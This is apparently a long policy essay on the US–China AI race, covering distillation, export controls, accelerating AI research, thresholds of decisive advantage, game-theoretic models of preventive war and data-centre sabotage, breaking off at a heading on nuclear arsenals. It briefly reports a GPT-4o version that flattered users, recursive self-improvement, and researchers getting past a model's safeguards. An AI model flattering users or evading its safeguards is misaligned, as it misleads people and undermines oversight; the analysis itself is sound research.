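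In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's more capable model and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the rival's skill without repeating the research behind it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated use of the technique. Distillation works best on skills that the stronger model displays freely. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at general tasks.

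tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, and training environments bought from American suppliers. They single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and is relatively easy to stop. Espionage could close a gap faster, since a stolen copy of a model removes the whole delay at once. But a thief without enough chips could not run many copies, and would have to steal again when the next model appeared.

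Open-weight releases help everyone who is behind. Because the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese, much of the benefit goes to third countries and to American companies that build on them. These releases do little to bring China closer to the frontier, but they make the duopoly less complete. A state with enough chips can download and run a model four months behind the best one, so it does not have to accept either supplier's terms.

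Training algorithms also become more efficient. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023. DeepSeek's V3 took about a sixth as many, and the version released two years after GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. A country with fewer chips can therefore reach the previous year's frontier with the computing power it has. The leader benefits from the same improvements, however, and can use them to train more capable models.

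### What widens it

American restrictions had their clearest effect in November 2026. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, but the launch may slip into 2027, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests a gap of up to nine months, only weeks after the gap was reported to be at a record low.

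Export controls also encourage Chinese companies to replace American chips with domestic ones. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter by the end of that month. This suggests that export controls extend the US lead for only a limited time, though one good model doesn't prove that Chinese factories can make such chips in large numbers.

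AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead much more, because the country with the best models would also have the best automated researchers to build the next ones. The three leading American companies reported mixed figures on this in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimated that its AI agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

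Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

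These reports conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI and Anthropic measured how much of the work AI does, while DeepMind measured how fast its models improve. AI could take over a quarter of the work without speeding anything up if progress is limited mainly by the wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. Epoch's figures are weak evidence of some acceleration. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points on its index would take about seven months, but the open-weight models that trailed by eight points in 2026 were only four months behind. Mowshowitz made the same observation about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now". This evidence falls well short of showing that the leader's pace has doubled, but a doubling is worth working through because it would change what "months behind" means.

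### A rival six months behind

Suppose the leader and its rival both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index and the rival is six months behind. The gap is then seven points, and it stays at seven points and six months as long as both keep that pace.

Now suppose that automated research doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year while the rival continues at 14. Six months later the leader has gained 14 points and the rival seven, so the gap has doubled to 14 points. But the rival has only just reached the score the leader had when it sped up, so by the usual method of counting it is still six months behind.

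| Months since the leader sped up | Gap in points | Months since the leader had the rival's score | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's current score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 21 | 9 | 18 |
| 24 | 35 | 15 | 30 |

After a year, the gap in capability has tripled, but the delay has grown by only half, to nine months, because the leader passed the rival's current score three months after speeding up. At its own pace, the rival would need 18 months to reach the leader's current score. A government that tracked only the delay, the usual measure of the lead, would see no change for the first six months, when responding would be easiest.

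If the rival can instead copy everything the leader does after six months, the gap doubles to 14 points and stays there, because the rival speeds up as well. The more of China's progress comes from American models, the closer the real situation is to this case, and the more a successful ban on distillation would widen the gap. If the Americans slowed down, the borrowed part of Chinese progress would slow too, but the homegrown part would continue. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer think we can learn little from the current delay about how much an American pause would shrink the lead.

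The example simplifies reality in at least two ways. The pace of progress would not double overnight, and nobody knows how many index points amount to a military advantage.

### Two states and many companies

In Waltz's theory, great powers decide for themselves how much strength to build, but in AI, companies make most of those decisions. By Segal's figures, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese frontier as dozens of firms with unusual origins. DeepSeek, for example, began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. China doesn't depend on any single company, and Gul adds that outsiders have trouble predicting where the next strong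 model will come from.

None of these companies is simply an arm of its state. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. The government has also restricted American labs' releases. In 2026 it temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards, and initially told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. Anthropic has tried to influence the government in turn. Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that the company urged Washington in July to tighten export controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access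 to Chips* describes the government and the American labs clamping down on Chinese developers at the same time.

Segal writes that there is little question the Communist Party is in command in China, and he counts the stability of that arrangement as a competitive advantage. But the Party can command strategy without controlling each AI release, and Chinese firms compete with one another as fiercely as with foreign ones.

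When it comes to war, this is still a contest between two powers, because only the two governments have armies and nuclear weapons, and each can compel the companies on its territory. But the number of companies matters a great deal for arms-race stability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep racing one another even if every Chinese lab closed. Beijing would probably see much of that commercial competition as an American effort to get ahead of China, and the motive would matter little to a trailing power.

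### Hope for the laggard and fear for the leader

The US lead has varied between four and 14 months, so it does not look permanent to either side. Surprises like Kimi K3 give China reason to think it can still catch up. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who expects Chinese labs to follow closely even if Americans reach superintelligence first, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A government that believes this has good reason to keep investing and little reason to risk a war.

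In Washington, the same surprises encourage the opposite feeling, that the lead could disappear with one release and should be protected with chip controls and used while it lasts. Fortune noted that K3 could strengthen either those who want looser rules for American companies or those who want to cripple China's AI sector. Both policies would speed up the competition.

The lead has changed quickly, but the trailing side has so far had time to respond, mainly because imitation is fast. A volatile lead is bad for arms-race stability, since both governments can believe that one more effort will win the race. It does less harm to crisis stability, and may even help, as long as the trailing side expects to take the lead eventually. That expectation is fragile because it depends on access to American chips and models, and the United States is now trying to cut off both. If automated research also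 began to widen the gap, Beijing could lose its reason to be patient well before published estimates of how many months it is behind had changed much.

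## Whether anyone could tell when a lead becomes decisive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a strict definition of decisive strategic advantage, under which a state must be able to get the outcomes it wants through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage, which would let a state achieve its aims with almost no harm to itself. If the United States could defeat China in any war but might lose several cities doing so, it would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and might never use it.

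Delaney also points out that no particular level of capability makes a lead decisive. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is probably safe even if Americans build superintelligence a week earlier. A government trying to spot a decisive lead therefore has to judge the gap between two advancing programmes, one of which it sees only from outside.

### How a threshold could flip a balance

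Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one of them permanently behind in AI. The trailing nation can wait or try to cripple its rival's programme. If AI's benefits rise smoothly with investment, the trailing nation loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI's abilities jump at some level of investment and the jump brings decisive advantage, it may lose more by waiting than by attacking. The forces on each side today could be identical in the two cases, which differ in how capability will grow. Neither nation knows that in advance.

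In military planning, a gradual improvement in looking ahead could produce a sudden advantage. Many operations contain traps, meaning moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several decisions later. Suppose a trap springs at the tenth decision. A planner who can look eight decisions ahead falls into it, and looking nine ahead doesn't help. A planner who can look eleven ahead avoids the trap and can also set it for an opponent who can't see that far and who might not discover the change until losing.

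Scientific progress can also have thresholds. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. At that pace, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines is first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of what is now expected by the end of that submarine's life. Submarines might stay safe through many improvements in sensors and then become vulnerable after one more.

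They also describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. A country could then cross a threshold in one field while trailing in most others, and an overall index of AI capability would give little warning.

### Nuclear weapons were easier to count

Rivals could observe the objects and events that marked nuclear thresholds. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test within days in 1949. Once satellites could photograph silos, analysts could use the number of missiles, their accuracy and the number of submarines at sea to estimate how many warheads would survive a first strike. New photographs could correct their mistakes, as the first ones had corrected the belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles.

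Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a fixed unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same amount of extra heat. An apparent large leap may therefore reflect the choice of test. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, counted in human working time. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had almost no tasks hard enough to challenge the model.

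AI companies have started looking for a better measure of AI capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model compresses text. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies can measure loss precisely, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in the skills that matter to an army.

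### How a small lead might become decisive

The best-known account of the fast path is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the growth rate of machine intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, each advance adds to the effort, and growth accelerates unless the difficulty rises as quickly. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting hours or days would probably leave one project far ahead, since competing projects are rarely only days apart, while a takeoff lasting decades probably would not.

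Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the self-improving stage an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human help. Critics of their *Superintelligence Strategy* replied that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion could make a lead of months insurmountable.

Suppose, for example, that both countries follow the same path, with the rival always six months behind. The first gain of 14 points on Epoch's index takes 12 months, and each further 14 points takes half as long as the last. The gap stays at seven points for the first year. It reaches 14 points after 18 months, 21 points after 21 months, and about 44 points little more than two months later, even though the rival has made no mistakes and is still only six months behind.

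On this schedule progress would become infinitely fast after 24 months, which is impossible, so something must slow it down. Chips could run short, experiments could take too long, or good ideas could become harder to find. The two camps mainly disagree about whether progress would slow before the gap became decisive.

Mazarr expects AI to improve unevenly, so that neither side faces a rival with an absolute advantage in every area. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI does make discoveries, scientists have to validate them and factories have to make the products, which can take years. He also thinks superintelligence will probably require new training methods, which makes uninterrupted progress toward it less likely.

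Pruet and colleagues offer some support for this view. They roughly estimate that in early 2026 the United States had more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI, enough to produce in a single day several times the text of all the books ever written. Yet this output had not changed the foundations of national power, either because the models weren't capable enough or because nobody had learned how to use them at that scale.

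Mazarr's argument is stronger for a missile shield, which needs factories, testing and years of construction, than for cyberattacks or better military planning, which need mostly software. A state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), though the spread of technology to rivals and improvements in defence could prevent this.

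### What 2026 added

Public test scores gave only weak evidence that AI progress was speeding up, but METR also examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The released models alone could still fit a single jump on an otherwise steady trend, but that explanation is hard to believe once the unreleased models are included.

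METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. This favours the fast path, but with a large reservation, because METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Google DeepMind's steadier figures also count against the fast path. A past doubling of the pace doesn't prove that it will double again, and is little guide to how quickly a country could turn better models into military power.

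The attempt to date the doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress may be more instructive than the doubling itself. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that the company meets when AI helps it make two years' worth of progress in one. In an August report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. By early November, Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

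On 9 November Anthropic stated that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The next day it announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met it, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's direction. He also notes that on 2 November Anthropic admitted it had missed a significant acceleration until after it happened.

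Anthropic wrote the definition in advance, held all the data and gave an outside evaluator unusual access, yet the two still could not agree on when the company crossed the threshold. A Chinese intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement from outside, about several companies at once. It would also have to judge whether the acceleration would lead to dominance, which is much harder.

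### Can a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each power to threaten sabotage against a rival's bid for AI dominance, which requires some idea of what would trigger the sabotage. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND object that, without an obvious point at which to attack, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. Delaney describes how the leading power could exploit the lack of a clear point by adding chips and enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a confrontation. David Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement could take only days or weeks, leaving a rival no time to respond.

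Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the recursion is a usable line, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also influence people without defining every case. If a rival still misunderstands, small acts of sabotage can signal that it has gone too far.

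The comparison with the power grid is limited because everyone would notice a national blackout, even though nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. With AI, a government might not know whether the forbidden act had taken place. Delaney's example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory has the same limitation, because NATO can follow the aircraft on radar. A government trying to prevent superintelligence also has to decide beforehand, using whatever its spies have found, while a court can decide what was reasonable after hearing evidence from both sides.

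Full recursion, where AI automates all of AI development, is a clearer threshold than "general intelligence", but it may come too late to be useful. Anthropic judged that its newest model was not close to replacing all of its researchers and engineers, yet the company's progress may already have doubled in speed. A government that waited for full automation could miss most of the acceleration, but if it acted against partial automation, it would be punishing a rival for something its own laboratories were probably doing too.

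Still, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that uncertainty can restrain a leader. A government that doesn't know how large a lead would be decisive can't safely approach that point, and may slow down well before reaching it. That could help arms-race stability but would probably hurt crisis stability, because the trailing government doesn't know either, and in a confrontation one alarming intelligence report might persuade it that its rival's lead had become decisive.

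### Would it be safer to hurry?

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, prefers fast, open progress because she thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In that period, governments don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend, or what would provoke them. She compares it to the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help governments predict how others will react to a blockade or sanctions, and hopes that rivals who use similar forecasts would at least share some expectations.

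Her argument assumes that general intelligence is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see some signs of progress, such as test results and the scale of training. On that timeline, hurrying might remove a decade of danger, but it would save much less time if the change is already under way. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

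Speed also leaves less time to correct mistakes. Brundage says that two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it, while outside testers now typically get between a few days and a few weeks. A government can't undo an attack the way OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. Washington wrongly believed in a missile gap for several years, whereas the whole contest in the example of accelerating progress above would last only two.

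Kreps's argument also depends mostly on openness, and a slower race that was equally open would bring the same clarity and leave more time to use it. A fast race makes openness harder. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers speed up, and Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't.

Uncertainty may even be keeping the peace for now. Pruet and colleagues suspect that governments are putting off costly decisions because they don't know whether AI will upset the military balance, and they call the result a possible period of "false stability". It could end as soon as one government became convinced, rightly or wrongly, that its rival was close to dominance.

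## Why a fast shift in power can provoke an attack

A government that thinks its rival is close to dominance has good reason to be afraid, but fear alone doesn't explain an attack. War is expensive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such a deal exists under very broad conditions. Suppose two equally strong states quarrel over territory worth 100, and war would cost each 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting (half of 100, minus 10), so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40.

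Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might fight instead of making a deal. First, governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do and have reason to exaggerate both, so they may miss a deal that both sides would accept. Second, they may find a deal but not trust each other to keep it. Fearon traced preventive war to this second reason, the commitment problem, because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to honour a deal. If a rising state could make a binding promise to be generous later, its growth would give nobody a reason to attack.

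*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains when a shift in power leads to war. To avoid war, the state that is weaker today has to offer the stronger one at least as much as the stronger one could get by fighting. The weaker state can hand over only so much at once, so part of its offer is a promise of future concessions. If the balance will shift far enough and fast enough, the weaker state will want to break that promise once it is strong. The stronger state foresees this, so it fights while it still has the advantage.

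Powell found the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks, where striking first suddenly changes the odds of winning, and behind disputes over things that give their owner power. Advanced chips are an example. If China accepted a limit on its computing power today, it would be in a weaker position in every later negotiation.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, which stands for everything they dispute. Each year of delay reduces the prize's value by a tenth, so the discount factor, *d*, is 0.9, and holding the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) = 10. One state is declining, so it wins a war with probability *p*₁ if it fights this year and a lower probability, *p*₂, if it fights later. The winner takes the whole prize for ever, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*.

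Attacking now is worth *p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The most the rising state can hand over this year is the entire prize, worth 1. Next year it will be stronger, and will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting, or nothing if fighting would be worse than giving in. The declining state therefore attacks if

*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*).

Suppose the declining state has an even chance of winning now, and war costs 2, or two years of the whole prize. Attacking is worth 5 − 2 = 3. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.4 by next year, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 2.8, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.45, waiting is worth up to 3.25, so it does not attack.

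The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.45 next year and to 0.4 the year after. Attacking is worth 3 to it in the first year and waiting is worth 3.25. In the second year, attacking is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 2.8. The state therefore never attacks, even though it ends up as weak as in the case that led to war.

| Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Attack pays if the later chance of winning is below |
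|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 42.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 41.1% |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | never |

Raising the cost of attacking from 0 to 3 hardly changes how large a shift the declining state will tolerate. Once the cost reaches 4, attacking is worth at most 1, which the rising state can match by handing over this year's prize, so no shift is large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

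### What nuclear weapons deter

A nuclear war would do either country far more harm than losing every dispute with the other for four years. As long as both expect retaliation, an open war to stop a rival's AI programme would be irrational, even for a government certain to fall behind. AI might one day put that retaliation in doubt. In 1969, when China had only a few nuclear weapons, Soviet officials sounded out other governments about a strike on its nuclear sites. The Soviet Union held back, though fear of retaliation was probably not its only reason.

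Nuclear weapons are a weaker deterrent to an attack that might cause nuclear war than to one that certainly would. If a limited strike has a one in twenty chance of leading to a nuclear war with a loss of 40, the expected loss is 2, and a strike that could decide the contest may be worthwhile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

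Sabotage costs less than war and doesn't have to defeat the rival. Suppose war would cost 4, so the declining state will not start one. Its threat to fight next year is worth 1 if its chance of winning stays at 0.5, but nothing if the chance falls to 0.4. Once the two states have settled this year's division, a secret operation certain to prevent that fall would be worth 0.9 to the declining state, and one with a one-in-four chance of success would be worth about 0.22. Hacking a data centre could cost much less than that, as long as nobody traced the attack.

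Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that when an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success makes it tempting. The usual example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making it. Writers in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, add that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, because preparing attacks is already their job.

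RAND's game-theoretic study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also finds that the US and China sabotage each other in equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would give both the most growth. Adding powerful new weapons, preemptive strikes or repeated rounds of play to the model makes the outcome worse. Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier in games of this kind, so its effect here probably depends heavily on the payoffs chosen for the model.

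Cyberattacks have also achieved less than theory suggests. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that they have rarely had broad or lasting strategic effects, because attackers struggled to predict the results, work around secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. AI agents could ease at least the shortage of experts.

### What an attack over AI would require

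*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) identifies four factors that would influence a government's decision: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive measures would work, their cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025) quotes these factors from a later version of the study in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. The worked example covers the first three. The fourth matters because a government that expects its rival to attack or blackmail it later gives up little by fighting now.

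The two RAND researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to build it will keep its advantage. But they think the probability of war is low, and that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

The worked example suggests a reason for that. A state with an even chance of winning will not attack if war costs 4 or more, but a state with an 80 percent chance could accept a cost of almost 7. The state with the better AI can therefore accept a higher cost of war, and it has more to lose when its rival catches up. This makes the United States the more dangerous party if it reaches AGI first, whereas the usual worry is that China would attack to end an American lead. One reassuring precedent is that the United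 States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, although many American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

Powell described another route to war, which requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival indefinitely can cost more than fighting once to try to eliminate the threat. Suppose two equal states each get half the prize but spend 0.3 a year on arms. Each keeps 0.2 a year, worth 2 in total, while a war that cost 2 would be worth 3 to either if victory ended the need for arms. Nuclear weapons remove this incentive too, since a war that cost 4 would be worth only 1. But a long and very expensive AI race would make each government more willing to consider proposals to end it by force.

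Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a preventive war over AI. They think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either government going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They do not rule out such a war, though, and think it would be especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Signs of this acceleration were theoretical when they wrote, but have since begun to appear in companies' own figures, which weakens their first reason for doubt.

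There are two further reasons to think war is less likely. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare", so the condition Powell's theory requires has seldom existed. An AI takeoff would have to be an exception for the theory to apply. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI's advantages in battle are easy to overstate, because armies adapt to their opponents. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to attack.

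### Leaders act on what they believe

In the worked example, both states know the odds. A later chance of 42 percent leads to war and one of 45 percent leads to peace, but no intelligence agency could tell the two apart. Superintelligence makes the odds even harder to estimate because nobody has seen it. Mueller therefore argues that stability depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI, or even its real military effects, than on what decision-makers expect them to be.

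RAND saw a small version of this in exercises where participants advised the US government on a sudden AGI breakthrough. Faced with the same events, participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response than the more cautious participants did, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

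American leaders talk as though the AI contest will have a winner. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet the Trump administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if the winner will dominate the world.

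Chinese leaders' views are harder to establish. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the early nuclear race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Delaney writes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

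This is good evidence that China has not organised its AI industry around superintelligence, but weaker evidence about what its leaders think in private. Stalin publicly played down the atomic bomb in 1946 while his scientists were working urgently to build one. Beliefs can also change quickly. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its independence, or at least its great-power status, if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He reasons that Chinese officials will understand AI better as its effects become visible.

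American talk of attacking could also influence those beliefs. A CNAS report recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how to block a Chinese AGI programme, and raises the possibility of preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. The OECD's AI-written register of AI incidents lists the report under the heading *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). An exercise is far from a plan to attack, but a Chinese official who already expected the worst might not see much difference.

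### Divided governments and a changing lead

Each state in the example is a single decision-maker. Delaney thinks this is somewhat accurate for China, but in the United States private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. That could make the commitment problem worse, because a president can't easily promise what Anthropic or OpenAI will do. It could also make China less afraid. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that an American company built.

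The example also has only one shift, whereas the AI lead has repeatedly widened and narrowed. Suppose war costs 2, and the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.4 for one year and then returns to 0.5. During that year, its rival has a 0.6 chance of winning that is about to fall to 0.5. Attacking is worth 4 to the rival and waiting is worth at most 3.7, so the rival attacks. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks a year earlier. If its chance dips only to 0.45, neither state attacks. A lead that changes hands is safe only if the swings are small or the cost of war is high enough.

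Even a realistic model could not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The theory is better at identifying dangerous situations, and a large, fast shift in power that both sides can see coming is among the most dangerous.

### Ways to avert an attack

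Mueller groups the possible remedies into defence, punishment and reassurance. Defence makes an attack less likely to work. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading computing across many protected data centres so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would put such resilience ahead of winning the race. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so the need for protection is no longer hypothetical. But defence costs money immediately, companies may refuse to pay for it, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected, including chip factories, power lines and the researchers themselves.

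Punishment makes an attack less worthwhile. Nuclear and conventional forces probably already deter any large open strike on American or Chinese data centres. Retaliating in kind against smaller attacks may not deter them, because a state that is losing the AI race might be willing to give up its own data centres to destroy the leader's. A government also has to know whom to punish, and Mueller sees no drawback in better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

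Reassurance makes waiting a better option for the declining state. In the worked example, with war costing 2, a state certain to keep a quarter of the prize every year would never attack, because waiting would be worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, however weak it became. But the state has to be certain, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. His most interesting suggestion is to build the promise into American AI by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. China would need a way to check that the AI had the rule, and the United States might not want to limit itself in this way.

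Nuclear weapons may already provide much of this certainty, if Fearon is right that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Chinese leaders who share his view have less reason to fear falling behind.

Defence and reassurance can also work against each other. A country that leaves its data centres exposed reassures its rival by giving it a way to punish bad behaviour, but also makes a preventive attack easier. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it more capable. Mueller's least expensive recommendation is that the leading country stop overselling what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington could manage this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make big promises to investors.

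## Whether AI could undo nuclear retaliation

China can safely fall behind in AI as long as its nuclear forces could still devastate the United States after an American attack, and the reverse is also true. In March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described on the 80,000 Hours podcast three ways an attacker might prevent such retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever its rival launched. AI might help with all three, and an attacker could combine them.

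### The two arsenals in 2026

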